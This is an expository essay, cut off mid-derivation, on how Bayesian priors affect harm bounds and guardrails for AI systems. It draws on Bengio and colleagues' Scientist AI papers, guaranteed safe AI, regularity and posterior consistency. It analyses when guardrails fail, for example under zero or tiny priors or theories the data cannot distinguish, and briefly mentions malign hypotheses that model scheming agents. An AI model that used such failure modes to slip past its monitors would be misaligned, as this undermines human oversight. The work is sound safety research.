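# Prior Probabilities and Safety Guarantees for Bayesian AI Systems

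## Priors, hypotheses and safety guarantees

A Bayesian AI system assigns probabilities to many hypotheses about the world and revises those probabilities as data arrive. Its starting probabilities are its prior. Some AI safety researchers want to build safety checks on this design. Before an AI agent acts, a Bayesian predictor would estimate the probability that the action causes harm, and a guardrail would block the action if the estimate exceeded a threshold. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called Scientist AI. One component generates theories that explain the data, and another uses those theories to answer questions.

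A system that keeps a probability distribution over theories can account for a disaster that only a less likely theory predicts, which a system that commits to its single best theory would overlook. The weakness of this approach is its reliance on the prior. If the prior omits a danger or assigns it a probability near zero, the estimate may miss it, and a safety claim based on that estimate can be false even if every calculation is correct.

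### Bayes' rule and a laboratory example

A hypothesis, or theory, here means a complete probabilistic account of how the observations, and any harm, come about. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, write a theory as τ and the one that in fact generates the data as τ*. The prior P(τ) is the probability of τ before the data D come in. The likelihood P(D | τ) is the probability that τ gives to the data that turned up. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

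P(τ | D) = P(τ) · P(D | τ) / Σ P(τ′) · P(D | τ′)

The sum runs over all the theories τ′, and the left-hand side is the posterior. To predict anything, including harm, the system uses the posterior predictive, which is the average of all its theories' predictions, weighted by each theory's posterior.

Suppose a system has to decide whether to allow a laboratory procedure, and it considers only two theories. The procedure causes harm with probability 0.001 under the benign theory and 0.9 under the dangerous one. The system assigns a prior probability of 0.99 to the benign theory and 0.01 to the dangerous one. Before any data, the predicted probability of harm is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.00999, or about 1 percent. The dangerous theory contributes roughly nine-tenths of that total, despite its low prior.

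Now the laboratory runs a small sealed trial and the mixture heats up. We assume, for illustration, that heating has probability 0.05 under the benign theory and 0.5 under the dangerous one. The products in Bayes' rule are 0.0495 and 0.005, so the probability of the dangerous theory rises from 0.01 to about 0.09, and the predicted probability of harm rises to about 8 percent. A second trial with the same result raises them to about 0.50 and 45 percent. Running the full procedure would also be informative, since one accident would raise the probability of the dangerous theory to 0.90, but the harm would already have happened. The sealed trial helps distinguish between the theories without hurting anyone.

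The starting figure of 1 percent matches neither theory. Before the trials, a guardrail with a 5 percent threshold would allow the procedure, even though the chance of harm is 90 percent under one of the two theories. A more cautious check uses the chance of harm under the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. The harm bounds discussed later are based on this idea.

### What "unsafe hypothesis" can mean

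People use "unsafe hypothesis" to mean at least three different things, and the meaning determines whether such a hypothesis may have zero probability.

The most literal meaning is a theory of the world on which some action is harmful, like the dangerous theory in the laboratory. There is nothing wrong with such a theory, and it may be true. If the prior gives it zero probability, the product in Bayes' rule stays at zero, so the harm estimate stays at 0.001 however many trials heat up. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) therefore require a prior that gives positive probability to every causal model in the class they consider. A causal model is in effect a program stating how each variable depends on others. The prior they have in mind favours short programs exponentially over long ones, so a theory that describes a complicated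 danger may start with a very low probability, but not zero.

"Unsafe" can also describe a theory that distorts the system's predictions. The 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues gives an example that involves no malice, in which the harm variable means that harm has occurred under one theory and that the records show harm under another. While the recording works, both theories predict the same data, so the ratio of their posteriors stays equal to the ratio of their priors. If a laboratory procedure then releases a gas that the detector cannot pick up, the log shows no incident. The recorded-harm theory predicted that entry better, so the posterior shifts towards the theory that is wrong about harm. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works on learned models of the environment, makes the general point that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety.

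A designer who could recognise the recorded-harm theory would lose nothing by giving it a prior of zero, but the data will not distinguish it from other theories. A malign hypothesis, which predicts well by modelling an agent that may shift its predictions to gain influence, is even harder to recognise. Excluding every theory that contains a scheming agent is not a real option, because schemers exist and a system with no theory of them would miss the dangers they cause.

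A trained model or policy can also be dangerous in itself, whatever hypotheses it weighs. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues define a dangerous Predictor as a trained network whose probability of causing a specified harm exceeds a threshold even when it operates behind the guardrail. Ideally, training would have zero probability of producing such a network, and they try to prove that the probability is at least small. This probability is taken over the networks that a training run might produce, given random initialisation and random data order, so it does not express anyone's belief about the world.

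One paper requires both that no causal model have probability zero and that dangerous Predictors have a probability close to zero. The two requirements are compatible because they concern different distributions, but one remark in the paper comes close to conflating them. It suggests that under a broad prior over causal models, mechanisms able to support a difficult harmful trajectory should occupy a small part of the model space, and this intuition motivates the later assumption that dangerous Predictors are rare. If the intuition is right, it is reassuring about Predictors, but it seems worrying as a claim about the world, because a prior that puts little weight on complicated routes to disaster will underestimate their probability if they are real.

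### The parts of a guarantee

A probabilistic safety guarantee consists of a statement, the assumptions under which it holds, and a failure probability δ. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives a simple example. If an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles without the test driver having to intervene, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. The statement is that the failure rate is below this bound. The main assumption is that road conditions stay as they were during the test, but the paper notes that human drivers may start to drive more aggressively around such vehicles once they are used to them. The paper does not give δ, which is larger than "probably" suggests. If failures occur independently at a constant rate, a vehicle that averages one failure per million miles still has about a 37 percent chance of driving a million miles without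 one. The test would have to cover three million miles to reduce that chance to 5 percent.

In a safety guarantee, δ bounds the chance that misleading data make the guarantee false, not the probability of harm. For example, if the guarantee is that the chance of harm is below 0.01 with probability at least 0.95, then δ is 0.05. A risk of harm below 0.01 may remain even when the guarantee is true. Neither number accounts for the possibility that an assumption fails, and if one does, δ no longer bounds how often the guarantee is wrong.

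Bengio and colleagues proved in 2024 that if the prior gives τ* a probability above zero, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm stays, at every time step, at or below a bound that the system can in principle compute. A companion result covers data drawn independently from one fixed distribution. It needs no δ, but it is hard to act on because the bound is guaranteed to hold only after some unspecified, finite number of observations.

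Dalrymple and colleagues had proposed the general template, which they called guaranteed safe AI. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does. In the laboratory example, the weighted pair of theories is the world model, "harm below 5 percent" is the specification, and the calculation that compares the two is the verifier.

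That definition makes the safety guarantee relative to the world model, so the guarantee depends heavily on the model. Dalrymple and colleagues ask that the model cover every potential future effect relevant to the specification, and they rank ways of building one on a scale from 0 to 5. Level 2 is a learned generator of causal models, which developers can test by checking whether it gives enough credence to particular models that human scientists have written down. This test would catch at least the omission of known dangers. Level 5 uses no world model and requires the specification to hold in every possible world, so it needs no prior. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this level for something like a system's sensors and rule it out for social phenomena.

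Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough by arguing that the guarantee can include uncertainty about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps supports a confidence of (1 − ε)ⁿ that its conclusion holds in the real world. If ε is 0.001, that confidence is about 90 percent over a hundred steps and 37 percent over a thousand. They add that every safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. This is fair, but ε is itself a belief about how good the model is, and it also has to be justified.

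The effort to put the template into practice has since changed direction. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched Safeguarded AI, a programme led by Dalrymple, to show that AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees and to build consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind verified "gatekeepers". In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple said he had stopped the dedicated machine-learning track because frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought many of the capabilities it was meant to develop would arrive anyway. Ammann's revised thesis, set out in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moves the £18 million earmarked for that track into verification tools and makes cybersecurity the first application. Ammann also considers timely international consensus on gatekeepers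 less likely than before. The programme is due to end in late 2027. Dalrymple is now its technical advisor, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page.

This partly postpones the question of priors. When engineers verify software, the world model consists largely of the meaning of the code and the behaviour of the machine, which other engineers have already written down. The weight a prior gives to an unfamiliar theory of chemistry therefore matters very little. Ammann still wants a framework that can express both Bayesian uncertainty and Knightian uncertainty (the kind to which nobody can attach a single probability), and names epidemiology and clinical trials among possible later applications. At present, research on Scientist AI deals more with priors over an open-ended world. In that research, the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues sets out requirements rather than a finished design.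 For instance, it specifies what the step that turns raw text into training data must achieve, but gives no completed algorithm for it.

### Whose uncertainty the prior expresses

In the laboratory example, 0.99 and 0.01 were the system's probabilities. Someone deciding whether to deploy the system may assign different ones. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider a designer deciding whether to release an agent into an environment. The prior is a probability distribution over how the environment behaves, what state it is in, and what the designer wants. They interpret this prior as the designer's beliefs, whereas much earlier work interprets such a prior as the agent's initial beliefs.

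Their reason seems right at first glance. A prior that a designer builds into an agent is part of the algorithm and helps determine what the agent does. Judging the agent's behaviour relative to that prior would mean using one part of the machine to evaluate the whole. The built-in prior should therefore be evaluated along with the rest of the agent, and the standard should be the beliefs of the designer or of some third party.

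The laboratory example shows how much this can matter. A system that gives the dangerous theory a prior probability of zero reports a harm probability of 0.001, which is exactly correct under its own prior. A designer who holds the original example's priors of 0.99 and 0.01 gets ten times as much, and an outside reviewer who gives the dangerous theory 0.2 gets 0.18. After two trials with heating, the designer's harm probability is 0.45, while the system still reports 0.001. Checking the system against its own beliefs would not reveal this gap.

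Part of the designer's uncertainty is empirical, since the designer may not know how the environment works. Another part, which Marklund and colleagues call specification uncertainty, would remain even if the designer knew all the facts. A designer might be able in principle to write out the workings of the environment, or their own preferences, as a computer program, but they don't know which program it will be until they have done the work. In Marklund and colleagues' set-up, uncertainty about the designer's preferences is entirely specification uncertainty. This suggests that no number of sealed trials in the laboratory would settle what should count as harm.

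The designer's prior is not neutral either. Marklund and colleagues measure catastrophe on a scale between the value of not deploying the agent and the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. In their worked example, a small grid world, these values are about 7.8 and 0. They describe the distributions behind the numbers as quite arbitrary, and concede that the gap would be negative under a contrived prior in which the world starts near its worst state and human activity makes it worse. Their definition of catastrophe would then no longer make sense. Using the designer's prior instead of the agent's to measure catastrophe removes a circularity, but someone still has to justify the designer's numbers.

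The guarantees described above fare differently by this standard. In the 2024 result of Bengio and colleagues, the probability 1 − δ is a probability under τ*, the theory that really generates the data. The system's prior enters only as a property of the system, through whether it gives τ* any weight and how much. An evaluator can examine and dispute both points. The 2026 theorem of Bengio and colleagues instead measures harm by the Bayesian posterior that training pushes the Predictor to match. They state that safety holds relative to that posterior rather than to the true distribution, and that the theorems do not settle whether the posterior recognises the relevant hazards. They add that the full safety case also needs a prior and a dataset chosen on purely epistemic grounds. Much depends on this last requirement, because a Predictor could match its posterior perfectly, satisfy the theorem,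 and still approve the laboratory procedure if the prior had made the dangerous theory too improbable for the available data to make it credible.

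## Why evidence cannot revive a hypothesis given zero probability

The proof that no data can raise a prior of exactly zero takes one line. For any hypothesis τ and any data D that have positive probability,

P(τ | D) = P(τ and D) / P(D) ≤ P(τ) / P(D)

If P(τ) is 0, the right-hand side is 0, and so is the posterior. Collecting more data doesn't help, because each posterior serves as the prior for the next observation.

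Suppose the laboratory moves to a weaker kind of sealed trial, and every result favours the dangerous theory by two to one, which doubles its odds against the benign theory. A prior of 0.01 means odds of 1 to 99, and ten results raise them to 1,024 to 99, a probability of about 0.91. If the prior is one in a million, the odds are about even after 20 results. If the prior is zero, the odds stay at zero after any number of results.

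| Prior of the dangerous theory | After 10 results | After 20 results | A guardrail with a 5 percent threshold starts to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.9999 | after 3 results |
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.51 | after 16 results |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | never |

A small prior therefore causes a delay. Halving it adds about one result to the delay, and even a hypothesis with a prior of one in 10¹⁰⁰ reaches even odds after 333 results. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* uses log odds, a scale on which each of these results adds the same fixed amount, to explain why zero is different. Zero probability is infinitely far down that scale, so no finite amount of evidence can raise it.

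The proof assumes that the data have positive probability. If every theory with any weight gives the data probability zero, Bayes' rule divides zero by zero, and Bengio and colleagues leave the posterior undefined. The laboratory can't count on this to expose the mistake. Under the benign theory, the original sealed trial heats up with probability 0.05, so twenty heated trials in a row have a probability of about 10⁻²⁶. Because this is still positive, Bayes' rule still applies, and a system that considers only the benign theory will attribute all twenty to chance.

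### Cromwell's rule and regularity

The statistician Dennis Lindley's Cromwell's rule, as stated in Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law*, is to assign a probability of 0 only to statements that logic can disprove, and 1 only to statements it can prove. The name comes from Oliver Cromwell's appeal to the Church of Scotland to think it possible that they might be mistaken. Lindley's example was the moon being made of green cheese. He advised giving this a small probability, perhaps one in a million, because if it were zero, even a crowd of astronauts returning with samples of the cheese could not raise it.

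Philosophers defend a similar rule called regularity, under which a rational agent gives a proposition a credence, or degree of belief, of 0 only if the agent is certain that it is false. David Lewis and Brian Skyrms both argued for versions of it in 1980. Lewis's main reason was the one-line proof, which implies that someone who starts at zero and learns by Bayes' rule would "stubbornly refuse to believe some propositions" whatever the evidence. Skyrms added that an agent with credence 0 in a live possibility would consider a bet fair even though it might lose the bet and could not win it.

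What regularity requires depends on what counts as possible. In *Staying Regular?*, Hájek rejects the version that covers every logical possibility, because "Clinton is the number 17" breaks no law of logic and may still deserve zero credence. He finds it more plausible to require positive credence only for live possibilities, roughly those the agent is not certain are false. This weakens regularity as support for a safety case, because a danger the designer never thought of may not be a live possibility for the system, which could then satisfy regularity while omitting that danger.

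Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, reconstructs the arguments of Lewis and Skyrms and rejects them all. He answers the charge of stubbornness by arguing that a conditional probability need not be a ratio of unconditional probabilities. On Karl Popper's account, for example, P(A | B) has a value even when B has probability zero, and that value can be high even if A started at zero. An agent can therefore come to believe A if what it learns also had probability zero. If nobody could ever learn something that had probability zero, leaving A at zero is not stubborn.

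This seems right for the infinitely precise propositions that most of the debate concerns, such as a physical constant having one exact value. It doesn't help in the laboratory case, where a heated trial is ordinary evidence with positive probability. The trial ought to count in favour of the dangerous theory, but even on Popper's account, a theory given zero probability stays at zero. So Lewis's argument still holds for the hypotheses that matter for a guardrail, even if it fails as an argument for regularity in general.

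The betting argument also applies to safety. Hájek imagines a choice between nothing and a million dollars if a random dart lands on exactly ½. Both options have an expected value of zero, but he prefers the one that might pay. Suppose instead that two laboratory procedures differ only in that one causes a disaster if a zero-probability theory is true. Their expected harms are equal. Easwaran would let the possibility of loss break the tie, which is sensible but gives weak protection, because the tie-breaker no longer applies if the riskier procedure is even a penny cheaper.

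### Darts, coins and infinitesimals

The main difficulty for regularity is that events with probability zero can happen. If a dart is thrown at random at a board, the probability that its centre lands exactly on the vertical line through the middle is 0. This is because the centre has probability 1/n of landing in a strip around the line that takes up 1/n of the board's width. The strip contains the line, so the probability of hitting the line must be smaller than 1/n for every n, and the only real-valued probability that small is 0. The same is true of every other vertical line on the board, yet the dart's centre will land on one of them.

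Lewis and Skyrms proposed using infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. Abraham Robinson had shown in the 1960s that one can add such numbers to the reals without changing the rules of ordinary arithmetic. The enlarged system is called the hyperreals.

Timothy Williamson argued in 2007 that infinitesimals do not help with an infinite run of coin tosses. In Easwaran's retelling, someone tosses two fair coins once a second forever, starting coin X at second 1 and coin Y at second 2. Let x be the probability that X always lands heads. Y's run differs only in starting later, so the probability that Y always lands heads is also x. But Y's tosses happen at the same times as X's tosses after the first, so x should also be the probability that X lands heads on all of those. That probability is 2x, because leaving out the first toss removes a factor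 of one half. If 2x equals x, then x is 0. The derivation uses only arithmetic that holds for the hyperreals.

A defender of regularity must deny one of the equalities. Weintraub, whom Easwaran cites, holds that Y's run of heads is more probable than X's. Easwaran agrees with Williamson that the probability is 0, but doubts that anyone has an intuition of exact equality. People may only be judging that neither run is more probable than the other.

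The same problem arises without an eternal coin. If we mark a point on a circle, then the point one radian further round, and so on forever, no mark ever falls on an earlier one. Rotating all the marks forward by one radian gives the same set without the starting point. So if a random dart is equally likely to hit a set and its rotation, the starting point has probability 0, even if probabilities can be hyperreal. According to *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities*, this failure of symmetry affects even simple countable sets, and physical laws that are the same everywhere and at all times could not determine regular chances. A defender of regularity can answer that real darts deviate from perfect symmetry by an infinitesimal amount. No experiment could refute this, but a principle about credence is a weak reason to believe a physical claim about darts.

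Hájek calls the dispute an arms race, in which the critics enlarge the set of possibilities and the defenders enlarge the number system. He thinks the critics can always win, because Alexander Pruss proved that if there are more possibilities than available probability values, some possibility gets zero. *Cardinality and Bayesian regularity* (Pruss 2012) presents an argument of this kind against infinitesimals. Defenders may try to choose the numbers to suit each set of possibilities. Hájek objects that standard probability theory fixes the range of values first, and that defenders of the alternative have yet to specify its addition rule.

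None of this matters much for a guardrail, because an infinitesimal prior would be useless anyway. If the dangerous theory starts at an infinitesimal ε, then n results that each favour it by two to one raise its odds to about 2ⁿ · ε, which is still infinitesimal for every finite n. Easwaran points out that, in general, only evidence that itself had zero or infinitesimal probability can raise such a hypothesis to an ordinary probability. The system would technically satisfy Cromwell's rule, but its harm estimate would stay at 0.001 plus an infinitesimal.

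Easwaran also doubts that a physical agent could have hyperreal credences in ordinary propositions. Standard set theory without the axiom of choice cannot prove that there is any function from real-valued physical facts to hyperreal credences, and he thinks it implausible that minds depend on matter in such a complex way. Among the alternatives he surveys, lexicographic probabilities look the easiest to build. The agent keeps an ordered list of probability functions and acts on the first one. If it observes evidence to which that function gives probability zero, it removes the function and uses the next one. But the benign theory allows heated trials, so the laboratory never produces such evidence, and the agent would never use a later function that contained the dangerous theory.

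### Too many hypotheses for the available probability

It is also impossible to follow the instruction "never assign zero" literally when the hypotheses form a continuum. Among mutually exclusive hypotheses, at most n can have a probability of 1/n or more, since n + 1 of them would add up to more than 1. Every positive probability is at least 1/n for some n, so one can list all the hypotheses with positive probability by starting with any that has probability 1, then adding those with at least 1/2, then those with at least 1/3, and so on. No list can contain all the real numbers between 0 and 1, so any prior over a continuum of hypotheses gives zero to almost all of them individually.

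Giving each exact value zero probability is usually harmless. Suppose q is the unknown chance that a sealed trial heats up, and the prior for q is uniform from 0 to 1. Each exact value of q, including 0.5, has prior probability zero. If 50 of 100 trials heat up, the exact value 0.5 still has probability zero, but the probability that q lies between 0.4 and 0.6 rises from 0.2 to about 0.96. A prior confined to values of q below 0.1 would give that whole interval probability zero, and no evidence could raise it.

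A designer can avoid the problem by admitting only countably many hypotheses. There are countably many computer programs, for example, so the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on can give each program a positive probability and still sum to 1. This is one reason Bengio and colleagues use a countable set of theories in their 2024 paper. For the general case, Pruss (2021) argues in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems* that the cases found in scientific practice need no new kind of number, only an ordinary probability measure that preserves "enough" regularity. Statisticians have several precise definitions of what might be enough.

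### Support and absolute continuity

The simplest is topological support, which contains a hypothesis τ* if every neighbourhood of τ* has positive prior probability. Defining a neighbourhood requires a distance between hypotheses. A common one is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two hypotheses assign to the same event.

Kullback-Leibler support uses a measure of evidence in place of distance:

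D(τ* ‖ τ) = Σ τ*(z) · log( τ*(z) / τ(z) )

The sum runs over the possible observations z. With logarithms to base 2, D is the average number of times one observation doubles the odds of τ* against τ when τ* is true. In the original sealed trial, where heating has probability 0.5 under the dangerous theory and 0.05 under the benign one, D is about 1.2 if the dangerous theory is true. The prior has τ* in its Kullback-Leibler support if, for every ε above zero, the hypotheses with D below ε have positive total probability.

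Kullback-Leibler support is more demanding than topological support. Suppose the true theory gives an explosion a probability of 0.001, and a rival theory agrees with it on everything else but moves that 0.001 to "no incident". The total variation distance between the two is only 0.001, but D is infinite because a single explosion would refute the rival. Lorraine Schwartz proved in 1965 that, for independent draws from one distribution, Kullback-Leibler support is enough for the posterior to concentrate around τ*, provided that statistical tests can distinguish τ* from hypotheses outside its neighbourhood.

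Let P now stand for the system's prediction of the infinite sequence of observations, averaged over all its hypotheses by prior weight. The truth τ* is absolutely continuous with respect to P if every event E with P(E) = 0 also has probability zero under τ*. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that, under this condition, the system's predictions of the entire future converge to those of τ* with probability one under τ*. They called this the merging of opinions. The condition holds whenever τ* has positive prior weight, because P(E) is at least that weight times τ*(E).

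The Kullback-Leibler condition can hold when absolute continuity fails, as happens with the uniform prior over q when the true value is 0.5. The system's prediction for the next trial converges to 0.5, but the event that the long-run share of heated trials is exactly one half has probability zero under P and probability one under the truth, and no amount of data changes this. A guardrail that looks one action ahead may need only convergence on the next observation, but a safety claim about the whole future might need more. Even full merging applies only to the stream of observations the system receives, so it guarantees nothing about a procedure that the laboratory never runs.

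### When full support is not enough

Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that, under mild technical conditions, if the truth is drawn at random from the prior and independent data are then drawn from that truth, the posterior converges on the truth with probability one. The truths for which it fails to converge therefore form a set of prior probability zero.

Doob's theorem allows the posterior to miss the truth on a set of theories to which the system's own prior gives probability zero. If a system gives the benign theory probability 1, the theorem holds even though the posterior will not converge on the truth if the dangerous theory is true. The theorem does guarantee convergence if the true theory τ* has positive prior probability by itself, because a set of prior probability zero cannot contain it. Bengio and colleagues use this step to prove that the posterior converges for their countable set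 of theories, and they point out that the step fails for uncountable sets.

David Freedman showed in 1963 that a posterior can converge on the wrong distribution when the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the true distribution but zero probability to the true distribution itself. In his example, the observations are whole numbers, and the true distribution is geometric, meaning each number is less probable than the one before by a fixed factor. The posterior converges on a different geometric distribution.

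A simplified construction in the laboratory shows how this can happen. Incidents are graded by severity, from 1 upwards without limit, and each grade is in truth half as frequent as the one below. The prior puts most of its weight on a mild theory, under which each grade is only a tenth as frequent as the one below. It spreads the rest over capped theories, which match the true proportions up to some highest grade and give anything worse probability zero. A capped theory with a high enough cap is arbitrarily close to the truth in total variation, so the truth is in the topological support. But every cap is eventually exceeded by some incident, which eliminates the theory with that cap. After 1,000 incidents, the worst is typically around grade 11, and only capped theories that allow that grade survive. Together they fit the data better than the mild theory by a factor of roughly 2¹⁵⁰⁰. The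 mild theory still ends up more probable if their combined prior was smaller than the reciprocal of that factor, and the prior weights can shrink so fast as the caps rise that this continues indefinitely. The system becomes practically certain of the mild theory and underestimates the frequency of severe incidents. Schwartz's theorem does not apply, because each capped theory gives probability zero to incidents that can occur, which makes its D infinite.

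The unlimited number of grades matters here. *On the Uniform Consistency of Bayes Estimates for Multinomial Probabilities* (1990) proves that, for a die with finitely many sides, priors with uniformly positive mass on all reasonable subsets lead to posteriors that concentrate near the observed frequencies for every possible sequence of throws. If a theory's probabilities for such a die are close enough to the true ones, it gives positive probability to every side that can come up.

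When there are infinitely many possible outcomes, Bayesian estimates can fail to converge on the truth. In *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, Diaconis and Freedman (1986) found examples of this that they describe as fairly natural. They studied measurements that scatter around an unknown centre, where the shape of the scatter is also unknown. Even the Dirichlet prior, a standard choice for unknown distributions, can give estimates that never settle on the true centre if a statistician uses it too aggressively.

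It can also be hard to tell whether a prior is safe just by looking at it. Diaconis and Freedman (1998), in *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression*, estimated an unknown function of a long list of yes-or-no variables. Their prior was a mixture of simpler priors, each of which let the function depend on only the first k variables. When the components were normal distributions, the estimates converged on the truth for every function. When the components were flat, the estimates usually failed to converge on the truth, even though flat distributions look less committed to any particular answer.

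The prior must not exclude the truth. For a countable set of hypotheses, this means giving τ* positive weight, which the harm bound of Bengio and colleagues also requires. For a continuum, the closest general equivalent is Kullback-Leibler support, with absolute continuity if the safety claim concerns the entire future. Giving a false hypothesis zero probability does not invalidate these results, however dangerous the world it describes. But the designer doesn't know which hypotheses are false, so the prior has to keep every dangerous hypothesis that the designer cannot rule out on other grounds, such as a proof that it contradicts itself. (Deliberately giving an action zero probability is a separate matter.) A clean safety record does not justify giving a hypothesis zero prior probability, because the record is data and belongs in the likelihood. There it can make a dangerous hypothesis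 very improbable, but later evidence can still raise that probability again.

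## Bounding harm when the true hypothesis has prior weight

If the prior gives the true theory τ* positive weight, a system can compute an upper limit on the probability of harm without knowing which of its theories is true. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a committee of wise members whose theories fit the available data equally well. Exactly one theory is correct, but nobody knows which. The committee has to decide whether an action is too dangerous. Averaging the members' probabilities of harm works well if most of them roughly agree with the correct member. But if nine of ten members put the probability at 0.001 and the tenth, who is right, puts it at 0.9, the average is about 0.09, a tenth of the true figure.

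The committee can protect itself by using the highest probability of harm that any member gives. That figure is at least as high as the correct member's, whoever that turns out to be, so it is a valid upper limit. This works as long as the correct member is on the committee, even if they persuade no one else.

In practice some theories fit the data better than others, so a Bayesian system needs a rule for which ones to consider. The natural rule is to consider those whose posterior is high enough. Most of the mathematics goes into showing that the true theory, τ*, meets this threshold, and the proof relies on τ* having positive prior weight.

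### The average and the worst plausible theory

In the laboratory example, the posterior predictive before any trials is about 0.01, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.05 allows the procedure. A guardrail that uses the more pessimistic of the two theories computes 0.9 and blocks it.

If the true theory were drawn at random for each laboratory, with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, about 1 percent of such procedures would cause harm across many laboratories, and the average would be the right figure for weighing harms against benefits. But in any one laboratory, only one of the theories is true. If it is the dangerous one, the average understates the risk by a factor of 90, and repeating the procedure there doesn't correct the error. A guarantee that has to hold whichever theory is true therefore can't rely on the average alone.

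In February 2024, Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* proposed a pessimistic rule under which an AI should reject an action if any plausible hypothesis predicts that the action would cause major harm. The correct hypothesis is itself plausible, so the rule rejects any action that the correct hypothesis predicts would cause such harm. If a thorough search finds no plausible hypothesis that predicts major harm, the action is safe to take. Bengio also explains that leaving out a plausible hypothesis is more serious than including an implausible one, because the omission can make the system confidently wrong about harm, whereas the extra hypothesis may make it reject a harmless action.

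However, the pessimistic rule ignores how probable each plausible theory is. It gives 0.9 whether the dangerous theory has a posterior of 0.01 or 0.99, as long as that theory counts as plausible. The system's caution therefore depends heavily on the plausibility threshold.

### Independent draws from one distribution

Bengio and colleagues analyse two cases. In the easier one, the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, as when a laboratory repeats a sealed trial under the same conditions. Each theory τ in their countable set assigns a probability of harm, h(τ), to any action the system might take.

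For an agent acting in an environment, an observation might be a transition, consisting of a state, an action and the next state. A theory predicts the probability of each next state, and h(τ) is the sum of those probabilities, each multiplied by the probability that the state is harmful. If the data don't record harm, a separate specification has to determine which states count as harmful. A language model might supply that specification, though perhaps unreliably.

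Their Proposition 3.1 assumes that τ* has positive prior weight and that no two theories describe the same distribution of observations. The posterior of τ* then tends to 1 with probability one, which is the convergence discussed earlier in connection with Doob's theorem. So there is some N such that, from the Nth observation onwards, τ* has a higher posterior than any other theory.

Proposition 3.3 turns this into a harm bound. The system looks for the theory τ̃ that maximises the posterior multiplied by the probability of harm, P(τ | D) · h(τ). From the Nth observation onwards, h(τ̃) is at least as large as h(τ*). The proof consists of two inequalities:

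P(τ* | D) · h(τ̃) ≥ P(τ̃ | D) · h(τ̃) ≥ P(τ* | D) · h(τ*)

The left-hand inequality holds because τ* now has the highest posterior, and the right-hand one because τ̃ maximises the product. Dividing both ends by P(τ* | D) gives h(τ̃) ≥ h(τ*), which is the bound. The proof requires τ* to have positive prior weight, because otherwise τ* would never have the highest posterior and the final step would divide by zero.

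The same proof works for any bounded, non-negative quantity that the theories predict, such as the share of a building that a fire would destroy.

By Bayes' rule, P(τ | D) · h(τ) is proportional to the probability that τ would have if the action went ahead and caused harm. So τ̃, which the system identifies before acting, is the theory that such harm would make most probable. In the laboratory example, the products are 0.009 for the dangerous theory and 0.00099 for the benign one, so τ̃ is the dangerous theory and the bound is 0.9.

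The main weakness of the result is that N is unknown. Suppose the dangerous theory is true but its prior is only one in a million. Its product is then 0.0000009, far below the benign theory's 0.001, so the rule picks the benign theory and gives a bound of 0.001, which is too low by a factor of 900. If the laboratory runs the weaker sealed trials described earlier, and every result doubles the odds of the dangerous theory, the rule switches to the correct bound after 11 results. The proof applies only after 20, when the dangerous theory becomes the more probable one. In practice the results would be mixed and the delay would depend on luck. The system also can't check whether the delay is over, because checking that the true theory ranks first requires knowing which theory is true.

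The Kullback-Leibler divergence D(τ* ‖ τ), the average number of doublings of the odds per observation, gives a rough estimate of how long the true theory takes to overtake a rival. In the original sealed trial it is about 1.2, so overcoming a prior of one in a million takes about 17 trials on average. A rival that differs only slightly from the truth might have a value of 0.001, and overtaking it would take more than a thousand times as long. With infinitely many theories, there may be no slowest rival, and so no maximum delay. Bengio and colleagues do not derive a rate of convergence, but they note that one would follow under extra assumptions, such as a single finite bound, across all rivals, on the variance of the evidence from each observation.

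The proposition's guarantee depends on the assumption that no two theories describe the same observations. A third theory of the laboratory might give the same 0.05 chance of heating as the benign theory but a 0.9 chance of harm from the full procedure. No sealed trial can distinguish the two. If they are the only theories and the dangerous one has a prior of 0.001, its product stays at 0.0009, just below the benign theory's 0.000999. The rule therefore gives a bound of 0.001 after any number of trials, even if the dangerous theory is true and the chance of harm is 0.9. A guardrail should protect against theories that agree about the data but disagree about harm, and the proposition excludes them.

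### Data of any kind

An AI agent's actions affect what it sees next, and its behaviour changes as it learns, so its observations are not independent draws from one distribution. Bengio and colleagues therefore prove a second harm bound that allows each observation to depend on all earlier ones. This bound also allows different theories to make identical predictions about the data.

Under these conditions the posterior of τ* need not tend to 1. The proof relies on a weaker fact, which is that the posterior of the true theory is unlikely ever to fall far below its prior. It starts from the inverse of that posterior:

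W = 1 / P(τ* | D)

If W becomes large, the data have misled the system. Suppose the next observation is z. Let τ*(z) be its true probability given the past, and m(z) the posterior predictive's probability for it. Bayes' rule multiplies the posterior of τ* by τ*(z)/m(z), so it multiplies W by m(z)/τ*(z). To find the average of this factor over what might happen next, we weight it by the true probabilities:

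Σ τ*(z) · m(z) / τ*(z) = Σ m(z) ≤ 1

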